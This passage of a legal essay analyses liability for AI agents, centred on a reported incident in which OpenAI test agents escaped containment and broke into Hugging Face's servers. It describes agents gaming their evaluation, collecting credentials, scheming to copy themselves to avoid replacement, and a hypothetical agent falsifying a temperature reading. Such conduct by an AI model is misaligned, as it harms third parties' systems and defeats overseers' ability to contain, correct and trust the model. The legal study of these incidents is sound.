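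In the last version, the agent schemes for a goal of its own. It has found out that the company plans to replace it, so it breaks into the carrier's servers to store a copy of itself there. A human employee who broke in for private reasons would normally be acting outside the scope of employment, so the employer would not be vicariously liable, that is, liable for someone else's wrong. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him the data, but the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

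By this analogy, the worse an agent's misalignment, the weaker the company's vicarious liability. A developer would have to pay if its agent cheated on a task, but might not if the agent secretly pursued its own goals. Traces that revealed a hidden goal would alarm safety researchers but would also be the developer's best defense. The developer would usually hold those traces and could choose how to describe them.

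The attack on Hugging Face looks like conduct within the scope of employment. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by unauthorized methods, and nearly all the agents whose traces METR classified had aims connected with passing the test. Some also sought to help other agents or collect credentials, but under the Restatement, mixed motives do not take an employee's conduct outside the scope. A ban by OpenAI on other methods would not be enough to put the attack outside the scope either. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a hotel company's antitrust conviction even though the purchasing agent responsible had acted against company policy and direct instructions.

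OpenAI could reply that cheating served none of its purposes, because it wanted an honest measurement and the agents were trying to corrupt it. This argument has some force, but employees who fake results to meet a target also deprive their employer of accurate information, and they are usually still acting within the scope of their employment.

California courts use a broader rule that would weaken the defense. An employer can be liable if the employee's wrong grew out of the job or was a risk typical of the business, even if the employee had no wish to serve the employer. In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the state's supreme court allowed a woman to hold the city liable after an on-duty police officer used his authority to rape her, even though the rape served no purpose of the city's. A company that trains persistent agents and tests their hacking skills could have trouble arguing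 that a break-in by one of them is not a typical risk of its business, whatever the agent's goal was.

### If the agent is only a tool

The obvious objection is that an AI agent isn't an employee. The Restatement's commentary likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It states that a program's malfunction, even one nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other instrument. Mukherjee and Chang also describe AI systems as property under current law.

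If a crane drops its load on a passerby, the crane's owner cannot argue that it was pursuing its own purpose rather than doing its job. Treating AI agents as tools therefore avoids the odd result that an agent's scheming protects its developer.

The owner of a crane is not automatically liable for harm it causes. An injured passerby normally has to show that someone was careless or that the crane was defective. The crane also has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. Treating an AI system like a crane therefore suits a plaintiff who can prove carelessness and wants only compensation, but it makes a prosecutor's job harder when the charge requires intent, because the prosecutor must then prove that a human had it.

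The scheming defense is also limited because vicarious liability is only one basis for suing an employer. An employer remains liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising staff. A developer that proved its agent had a secret goal would invite questions about how the agent acquired it. The defense would be most useful where the plaintiff or prosecutor had to rely on the agent's intent, as in a hacking case.

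### Who intentionally accessed Hugging Face?

The offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that best fits the attack is taking information through intentional unauthorized access. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. Justice Department policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

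The agents come closest to meeting this requirement. But the offense applies to "whoever" accesses the computer, and a federal appeals court has held that an AI agent doesn't qualify. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon tried to stop Perplexity, an AI company, from letting customers shop on Amazon through an AI assistant in Perplexity's browser. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They limited the decision to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

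The ruling probably doesn't help OpenAI, which had no customer to whom it could attribute the access. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, interprets the decision as depending on where the agent communicates from. Perplexity's assistant worked through the browser on the customer's computer, and Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon directly. The ExploitGym agents ran in OpenAI's research environment on tasks that OpenAI had set. On that reasoning, OpenAI itself probably accessed Hugging Face, using the agents as tools. A prosecutor then couldn't rely on the agents' intent, because tools have no intent.

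That leaves OpenAI's employees. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said that it did not know about the agents' actions beforehand and neither instructed nor foresaw them. The warnings in May and June cast some doubt on the claim that it did not foresee them. But nothing published suggests that any employee knew about the break-in while it was happening, let alone wanted it. On the public record, no one who could be charged appears to have met the intent requirement.

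Most lawyers who have commented seem to agree. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not look to the CFAA as it now stands. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that violations are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had filed criminal charges.

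Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the attack would make it read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession. He is probably right, but no court has yet held that an AI agent can stand in for an employee.

That substitution would not condemn every developer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Techdirt reports that some were told everything around them was simulated. An employee who sincerely believed that would have a good defense, but one who had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds, as the OpenAI agents did, would not.

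### Whether recklessness is enough

Some lawyers think recklessness is a more promising basis for liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a CFAA offense that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a path to the internet could count as reckless. They also cite a June 2026 executive order that directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

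The offense requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must be intentional. The prosecutor still has to prove that intent, and an executive order can't change what the statute requires.

The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. Porsche drivers brought *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) after a software update damaged their cars, and the company had chosen to send that update. In both cases a human decided on the access and only the damage was a surprise, whereas at Hugging Face the access was also a surprise.

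Even the claim that OpenAI was reckless is open to dispute. The legal news site Above the Law compares the test to a car crash test, in which removing the brakes is part of the procedure. It adds that removing safeguards is standard in tests of hacking ability, and that OpenAI clearly intended to keep the model contained. That describes the plan fairly, but it is less convincing about the weeks before the attack, when staff let the testing continue after seeing agents get out.

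Repeated incidents could change the analysis. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know. After several, he thinks, a company that lets it happen again does so at least knowingly. His argument would be strong if a company reran the same test with the same weak containment and the agents broke out again. It is weaker for a new model in a new setting, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from being practically certain that these agents will. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that knowledge satisfies the intent requirement.

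California's computer crime law is easier to satisfy. It covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under that law in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also relies on a new state statute that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that the company was aware its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June support part of that claim, but OpenAI could have known that its agents were on the internet without knowing that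 they were inside someone else's servers.

Legislators could close the gap by making the careless release of a dangerous system an offense in itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises that possibility for the United Kingdom in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, because the main British hacking statute dates from 1990, long before such agents existed. Mills reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

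California's attorney general has brought claims against OpenAI that depend much less on anyone's intent to hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint uses the word "knowingly" about developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, but alleges that the attack itself was "entirely foreseeable".

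## Foreseeability and the claim that no one could have predicted it

OpenAI has said that it did not foresee the attack, which California calls "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, because the legal test is what a reasonable developer in OpenAI's position would have anticipated, rather than what OpenAI itself anticipated.

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm within the scope of the defendant's liability. Foreseeability can affect duty, breach and scope, but courts apply it differently to each. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver stopped beside a California freeway for a snack. Another driver veered off the road, hit the truck and died, and his widow sued. The state's supreme court decided the question of duty by asking only whether stopping beside a freeway creates a foreseeable risk of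 a collision, which it does. The court left the jury to decide whether the truck driver had been careless and whether the crash was closely enough related to the risk he had created. The jurors put 10 percent of the blame on the truck driver and 90 percent on the man who died.

### Duty and the type of loss

Under the reasoning in *Cabral*, a developer that runs agents with strong hacking skills probably owes some care to the owners of computers the agents might reach. The type of loss Hugging Face suffered would be a bigger obstacle to its claim. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the company owed the businesses no duty to prevent purely financial losses, although it was easy to foresee that shops would suffer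 when their customers left.

Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems. If it sued in negligence to recover the cost of that work, it would probably have to argue that the agents had damaged its property, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

### Breach and what other labs do

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if

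B < P × L.

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring a test costs $200,000 and would prevent a break-in that would cost other people $5 million. Skipping the monitoring is then careless if the chance of the break-in is above 4 percent.

Foreseeability affects breach mainly through P, the probability of harm, which a court should estimate from what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand. A reasonable developer would have estimated a much higher probability after the warnings of May and June than before anyone had seen agents reach the internet.

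*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If so, OpenAI's precautions may have been fairly typical.

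But an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if they had carried working radios. The court held the owner responsible even though most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. OpenAI's reply also weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, since every major lab had identified the problem.

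### How broadly to describe the harm

Scope of liability, often called proximate cause, limits a careless defendant's responsibility to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. Courts seldom require the defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, so the result can depend on how broadly a judge describes what happened.

A Scottish case and an English case, both about burns, show how much the description of the harm matters. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy knocked one in. The vapor exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The Court of Appeal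 accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the injured man lost. He might have won if the judges had described his injury simply as a burn from hot liquid.

A lawyer could describe the Hugging Face attack as "an agent breaks out of a test and gets into someone else's computers". Any developer testing hacking skills should expect that risk, and OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. Another lawyer could describe the attack as "hundreds of agents organize on a message board and attack a company to find out how their test is scored", and it would be hard to blame anyone for failing to predict that.

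A sensible way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what the missing precautions were meant to prevent. Isolation and monitoring are supposed to keep agents out of other people's systems, whatever route they take and whatever they are looking for, so the broad description fits better. The agents' motive and teamwork explain how the harm happened, but they don't make it a different kind of harm.

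This approach also keeps the description from becoming too broad. If the question were only whether an AI system might do something harmful, the answer would always be yes. The law professor Ryan Calo gives a better candidate for an unforeseeable harm in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). He imagines a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel and learns that it does best when it starts the day with a full battery. One night it runs its gasoline engine in a closed garage to charge itself, and the fumes kill the people in the house. Precautions against crashes would not prevent this, and the car's designers may have had no reason to consider poisoning.

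Even the narrow description of the Hugging Face attack might not protect OpenAI, because its staff had noticed message-board activity in late May. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit suing OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and that the agents quickly built a new board, as Bot Mutiny reports. If so, the message board was one of the more predictable parts of the attack.

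But there is good reason to be wary of the word "entirely" in California's claim. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. Like the second group, jurors in a case about the attack would know how the test ended.

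### When a deliberate act comes in between

If a court accepts that the agents broke in on purpose, OpenAI might argue that the agents' decision was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts are more willing to treat a deliberate wrong as a superseding cause than a careless one, so the argument may look stronger the more purposeful the agents appear.

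Section 449 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) contains an exception that would usually defeat this argument. If the defendant was negligent partly because someone was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is intentional or criminal. Without this exception, a careless guard hired to keep burglars out could escape liability because a burglar got in, which is the harm the guard was hired to prevent.

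The California case *Richardson v. Ham* (1955) applied similar reasoning to a runaway machine. Construction workers left a bulldozer unlocked overnight on a hill. Some young men who had been drinking started it, found they could not stop it, and abandoned it. It kept going, hit a house and injured people. The court held that the owners could be liable because the danger that someone would meddle with the bulldozer was the reason they should have locked it.

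The precautions missing from the ExploitGym test were largely those that guard against agents choosing to go where they should not. If omitting them was careless, the agents' choice cannot excuse OpenAI. A court could therefore call the break-in intentional and still hold OpenAI liable for negligence.

Section 449 refers to the acts of a "third person", which an AI agent is not. But a superseding cause also depends on an independent actor. If the agent is only OpenAI's tool, nobody else's decision came between OpenAI and the harm. A court that treats the agent enough like a person for its decision to count as a superseding cause should also apply the exception in Section 449.

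An agent's secret goal might defeat vicarious liability, but it would not protect a developer that had carelessly left out the safeguards meant to catch such an agent.

A plaintiff still has to prove that the developer was careless. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer warned in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that developers might also escape liability if courts treat what a system learns after it leaves its designers as a superseding cause, because the designers could not foresee it. This argument is plausible for a product that keeps learning from its customers, but it is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents learned to work around their test on OpenAI's own systems, where OpenAI could have watched them.

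### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the state's suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims public nuisance and also alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public about how it tests its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

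The case for foreseeability relies partly on OpenAI's own warnings. The California Attorney General alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish their tasks. He also alleges that it deliberately removed protections during testing, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign is worse than missing it, but either could be careless. Breaking an internal policy is useful evidence of negligence but doesn't prove it by itself, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

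Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any of those incidents that happened before July 2026 would help show that OpenAI should have expected another one. Later incidents cannot show that, but they are a strong reason for a court to order changes now.

The same caution applies to the attack on RubyGems, an online repository of software packages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this attack took place in May but came to light only after July. The RubyGems attack makes the Hugging Face attack more foreseeable only if OpenAI knew about it at the time or would have known with reasonable monitoring.

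OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, so that people are not afraid to make repairs.

Unlike an ordinary negligence claim, the nuisance part of the suit may require proof of more than foreseeability. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted lead paint for use inside homes. That may be why Bonta alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The government in *ConAgra* did not have to show that the companies knew which children would be poisoned, so Bonta presumably would not have to show that OpenAI knew its agents would choose Hugging Face.

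A public nuisance must also interfere with a right that the public shares, and a break-in at one company does not fit that requirement well. Bonta answers that any product or service that uses the internet could be at risk next time. A week after filing the lawsuit, he repeated his claim that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits by then.

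### Owners of dangerous animals

The law has long had to decide what owners should know about things that act on their own. Under the traditional American rule, the owner of a wild animal such as a tiger is liable for the harm it does through its dangerous nature, however careful the owner was. A careful owner of a dog or a horse is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies unusual for its kind. People call this the "one free bite" rule, although the owner of a dog that has often lunged at visitors is on notice before it bites anyone. Some states, including California, have abolished this rule for dog bites by statute.

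In *Robots as Animals* (2009), Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed treating robots like domestic animals. The comparison suits AI agents in some respects, because an owner can be liable for what a dog does without anyone deciding whether the dog is guilty, and the dog's purposes are still evidence of what it may do next.

Developers now routinely publish safety evaluations that describe how their models have misbehaved. A report that a model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems looks much like a dog owner's letter warning the neighbors that the dog bites. The report may be even better evidence that later harm was foreseeable, because it is dated and usually describes the behavior in detail.

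However, the known tendency has to match the harm. A farmer who knows that his dog chases sheep does not necessarily know that it will bite a child. Similarly, a report that a model rewrites coding tests is weak notice that it will steal credentials from another company, while a report that it accessed the internet without authorization is much stronger notice. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an evaluation of one model may be little guide to the next, although models with similar training are more likely to share tendencies.

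The tendency must also be unusual for its kind, but if all advanced models sometimes escape their tests, escaping is not unusual for them. This suggests that the better comparison is with the tiger, whose owner is liable even without any warning that it was dangerous. OpenAI's argument that every major lab faces the problem would then support holding developers to a stricter rule than negligence.

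Using evaluations as proof of knowledge could also discourage developers from testing their models or publishing the results. Negligence law reduces that danger because failing to test a powerful model may itself be careless, so a developer cannot rely on ignorance as a defense. Laws such as SB 53 also require the biggest developers to publish some of their safety work. But a company could still describe alarming results in vaguer language, and it would have a financial reason to.

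### The nonprofit's suit and the autonomy defense

LASST sued on September 29, before California did. Its suit alleges hacking but relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires LASST to show that it was itself injured. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting.

LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing if it diverts staff time to counter an unfair practice, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare for the lawsuit.

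The group is asking for an order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. It might do little to prevent another incident like July's, since OpenAI would probably say again that it had not known. An order requiring specific safeguards would be easier to enforce.

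Both sides may argue about AB 316, the California statute that LASST cites to rule out the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Under the statute, OpenAI could not defend against a damages claim from Hugging Face just by saying that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not create liability. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, and the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer may therefore still argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what happened.

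These arguments can be very close in practice, because a defendant would probably use the agent's independence to explain why nobody foresaw the harm. A judge would have to let jurors consider that independence when deciding what was foreseeable, but tell them that it is not an excuse in itself. In the Hugging Face case, the warnings of May and June would probably matter more to the jury than the distinction between these arguments.

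### The European rule on unexpected behavior

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with unpredictability more directly. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that the behavior causes.

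In much of the United States, a plaintiff who says that a product's design was defective must show that a safer design would have reduced foreseeable risks.

Under the European rule, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defense. Proving this is much harder than showing that a reasonable company would have missed the problem. Researchers have been publishing examples of specification gaming for years, so a developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the general tendency. The defense might have more success with a specific behavior like that of Calo's car.

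The directive would not help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. In addition, most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The directive is better suited to a case where a household AI assistant deletes someone's family photographs while trying to free up storage.

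### Whether foreseeability suits AI at all

Some scholars would rely much less on foreseeability. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the law professor Anat Lior argues for strict liability, which applies even to a defendant who took reasonable care. Negligence assumes that people can anticipate what their activities may do and adjust their precautions. AI systems can produce results that their makers neither expected nor can explain afterwards, so under a negligence rule the victims of the most surprising failures may get no compensation. Lior would instead hold the people or companies behind an AI system liable for it, roughly as employers are liable for their employees. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on different grounds. He thinks courts should treat the development of some advanced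 systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

Neither proposal removes the need to consider foreseeability. The usual American test for an abnormally dangerous activity requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The comparison with employers raises the question of when an agent is acting outside the scope of its job.

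The Hugging Face attack is not a very good example of the problem Lior describes. Its details were strange, but OpenAI had foreseen the general danger that agents with hacking skills would escape and hack somebody, and had built an enclosure to prevent it. Negligence law can handle a case like that. It works less well when the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent escaped anyway, because the victim then has to bear the loss from an experiment that somebody else chose to run.

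Strict liability would also spare victims having to prove what a developer should have known, when most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. Bonta has subpoena power, and he alleges that OpenAI gave him little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An ordinary victim would have to sue before they could demand even that.

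## Accident and fortuity in liability insurance

A company that has to pay for harm its AI agent caused will usually ask its liability insurer for the money. Whether the insurer must pay depends partly on whether the harm was an accident. Harm can be an accident even if the company was careless.

### Why insurance needs chance

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. It can set a price only if losses happen partly by chance. The arrangement would fail if customers could cause losses at will and then collect. New York's insurance statute therefore defines a fortuitous event as one that is, or that the parties assume to be, "to a substantial extent beyond the control of either party".

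*Fortuity, Intent, and Causation in Liability Insurance Law* (Scheuermann, 2017) distinguishes the fortuity requirement from moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. A man who starts a bar fight controls his first punch, so the injury isn't a matter of chance for him, but he is probably not thinking about his homeowner's policy. Moral hazard is the more realistic worry for an AI company, which might skip expensive monitoring because it has insurance, without wanting anyone to get hurt. Insurers usually address moral hazard with higher prices, deductibles and conditions on coverage.

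Knutsen and Stempel (2022), in *Insuring Fortuity—and Intent*, point out that people may not know whether a loss will happen, when it will happen or how large it will be, and that an insurer can build a business on any of these uncertainties. Insurers already cover some intentional wrongs, such as defamation. Knutsen and Stempel conclude that conduct is uninsurable only when it makes a possible loss certain.

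### What the standard policy covers

Most American businesses buy a commercial general liability policy. It pays damages the business owes for bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence", which the policy defines as an accident, including repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions. A separate clause excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The business has to show that there was an occurrence, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The insurer must also pay for the business's legal defense if the policy might cover the claim, even if it turns out not to.

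A claim over the Hugging Face attack would probably fail before anyone had to decide whether the attack was an accident, because the standard general liability form covers damage to tangible property and states that electronic data is not tangible. Companies buy other kinds of insurance against hacking. An incident that causes physical harm is a better test of the general policy.

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run the heating in its office buildings. The company tells the agent to save energy but never to let the pipes freeze. One cold night the agent turns off the heat on an empty floor and falsifies a temperature reading so the frost alarm stays silent. It writes in its reasoning trace that a pipe will probably burst. One does, water ruins a photographer's studio on the floor below, and the photographer sues. Nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing.

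### Intending the act and intending the harm

The photographer didn't expect the flood, but that doesn't help the property company show that it was an accident. *Delgado v. Interinsurance Exchange*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2009, arose after a homeowner, Craig Reid, hit and kicked 17-year-old Jonathan Delgado. The two settled on the basis that Reid had carelessly believed he was defending himself, and Delgado then pursued Reid's insurer. Delgado argued that the attack was an accident because he had not expected it. The court replied that this reasoning would make arson, robbery and murder accidents too. It looked instead at the insured's conduct, and held that a mistaken belief in the need for self-defense did not make deliberate blows accidental.

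Reid meant to strike Delgado and to hurt him. Courts disagree more when someone intends the act but not the harm. Scheuermann counts eleven states, including California, where courts require the act itself to be accidental. Elsewhere, as in New Jersey, courts ask whether the insured intended or expected the injury. California courts have found no accident when a landowner hires workers to cut down trees she wrongly believes are hers, because she intended the cutting. She would have a much better chance of coverage in New Jersey, because she did not intend to harm her neighbor.

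California courts accept that a deliberate act can lead to an accident if an "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" produces the damage. Without this exception, the California rule would leave drivers without insurance, since people drive on purpose. *Delgado* gives the example of a driver who speeds intentionally and hits another car. The collision is an accident because the driver did not choose it.

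Courts also disagree about how to apply the exclusion for expected harm. Most use a subjective test, which asks what the insured actually expected or intended. A minority use an objective test, which asks what a reasonable person would have expected. Knutsen and Stempel defend the subjective test. They argue that excluding everything the insured should have known about would exclude negligence, and that a liability policy that doesn't cover negligence would be nearly worthless.

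Under the subjective test, a company can lose a lawsuit because the harm was foreseeable and still collect from its insurer because it did not actually foresee the harm. The property company would be in that position if it had carelessly ignored warnings about the agent. Under the objective test, it could lose coverage because of those same warnings, at least if they showed that a flood was very likely.

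### An employee's deliberate abuse

The most helpful California case for the property company involves Ledesma & Meyer, a construction firm that managed a building project at a middle school and hired Darold Hecht as an assistant superintendent. A 13-year-old student later sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the firm had been negligent in hiring, supervising and keeping him. The firm's insurer argued that there had been no accident. A federal trial judge agreed, partly because the firm had hired Hecht on purpose and partly because the hiring was too remote from the abuse.

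The California Supreme Court rejected both reasons in *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company, Inc.* (2018). The firm hired Hecht deliberately, but the abuse could still be an unexpected and independent event from the firm's point of view. The student was suing the firm for its own negligence, so Hecht's intent did not determine whether the firm was covered. The court added that employers would otherwise have no coverage for negligent supervision whenever the employee acted deliberately, and that the threat of liability deters employers even when they are insured.

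Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had described the accident badly. California courts often write that "accident" refers to the insured's conduct. Liu objected that the firm hired and supervised Hecht deliberately, and that the accident was what followed. His version is easier to apply. The property company intentionally put an agent in charge of the heating, and the question is whether the falsified reading and the flood were unexpected consequences of doing so.

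### Deliberate design

A newer case favors insurers. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them for as long as possible and that this caused addiction, depression and self-harm. Meta asked its liability insurers to pay for its defense. In February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court applied California law and ruled in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that the insurers did not have to.

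He first asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct. Many of them accused Meta of negligence, but he relied on the facts alleged rather than the label. He looked for something inadvertent, like a misprint in an advertisement or the slip of a chainsaw, and found only business decisions meant to increase engagement.

He then asked whether the lawsuits described an independent and unforeseen event that caused the harm. Meta pointed to harmful posts by its users and relied on *Ledesma*, in which someone other than the insured had committed the abuse. Rennie thought Meta was more like an opioid distributor in an earlier case. That distributor's insurers did not have to defend it, even though doctors, pharmacists and users all came between its sales and the deaths. Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's posts in whatever way held children's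 attention, so the delivery of harmful posts was not an accident.

Part of this reasoning would exclude most corporate negligence from coverage. Rennie treated the claim that Meta "should have known" of the danger as a sign that the harm was a foreseeable result of deliberate choices, and therefore not an accident. But negligence always involves a foreseeable risk, and most corporate negligence involves a deliberate business decision. The student suing Ledesma & Meyer also had to show that the firm should have known Hecht was dangerous. If foreseeable harm from a deliberate decision could never be an accident, the firm's insurance could not have covered her claim.

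A better way to reconcile the cases is to ask how the harm relates to what the company was trying to achieve. According to the lawsuits, children became addicted because Meta's design succeeded in holding their attention. Hecht's abuse, by contrast, did not help the construction project. Rennie took a similar approach when he looked for a company's "undeniable, high-level motive", although he acknowledged that this was in tension with California's rule that subjective intent is irrelevant.

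His ruling also addresses only what the plaintiffs alleged, not what Meta did. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in one of the cases, and Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. He refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), explaining that a company can be liable for negligence under California law even if there was no accident. He took no position on whether Meta's conduct was in fact accidental.

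Meta appealed the liability insurance ruling against it to the Delaware Supreme Court in June (*Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (Malone and O'Neill, 2026) calls the decision potentially troubling for policyholders. Other judges may not follow it. *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* (Law360) reports that Google can now argue for similar coverage in California, before a different judge from the one who ruled against Meta.

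### Is the agent more like Hecht or more like Instagram?

The property company would compare its agent to Hecht. The company gave the agent a legitimate job and forbade it to let the pipes freeze, but the agent let them freeze anyway and hid the danger. The photographer is suing the company for supervising the agent badly, which is much the same claim the student made against Ledesma & Meyer.

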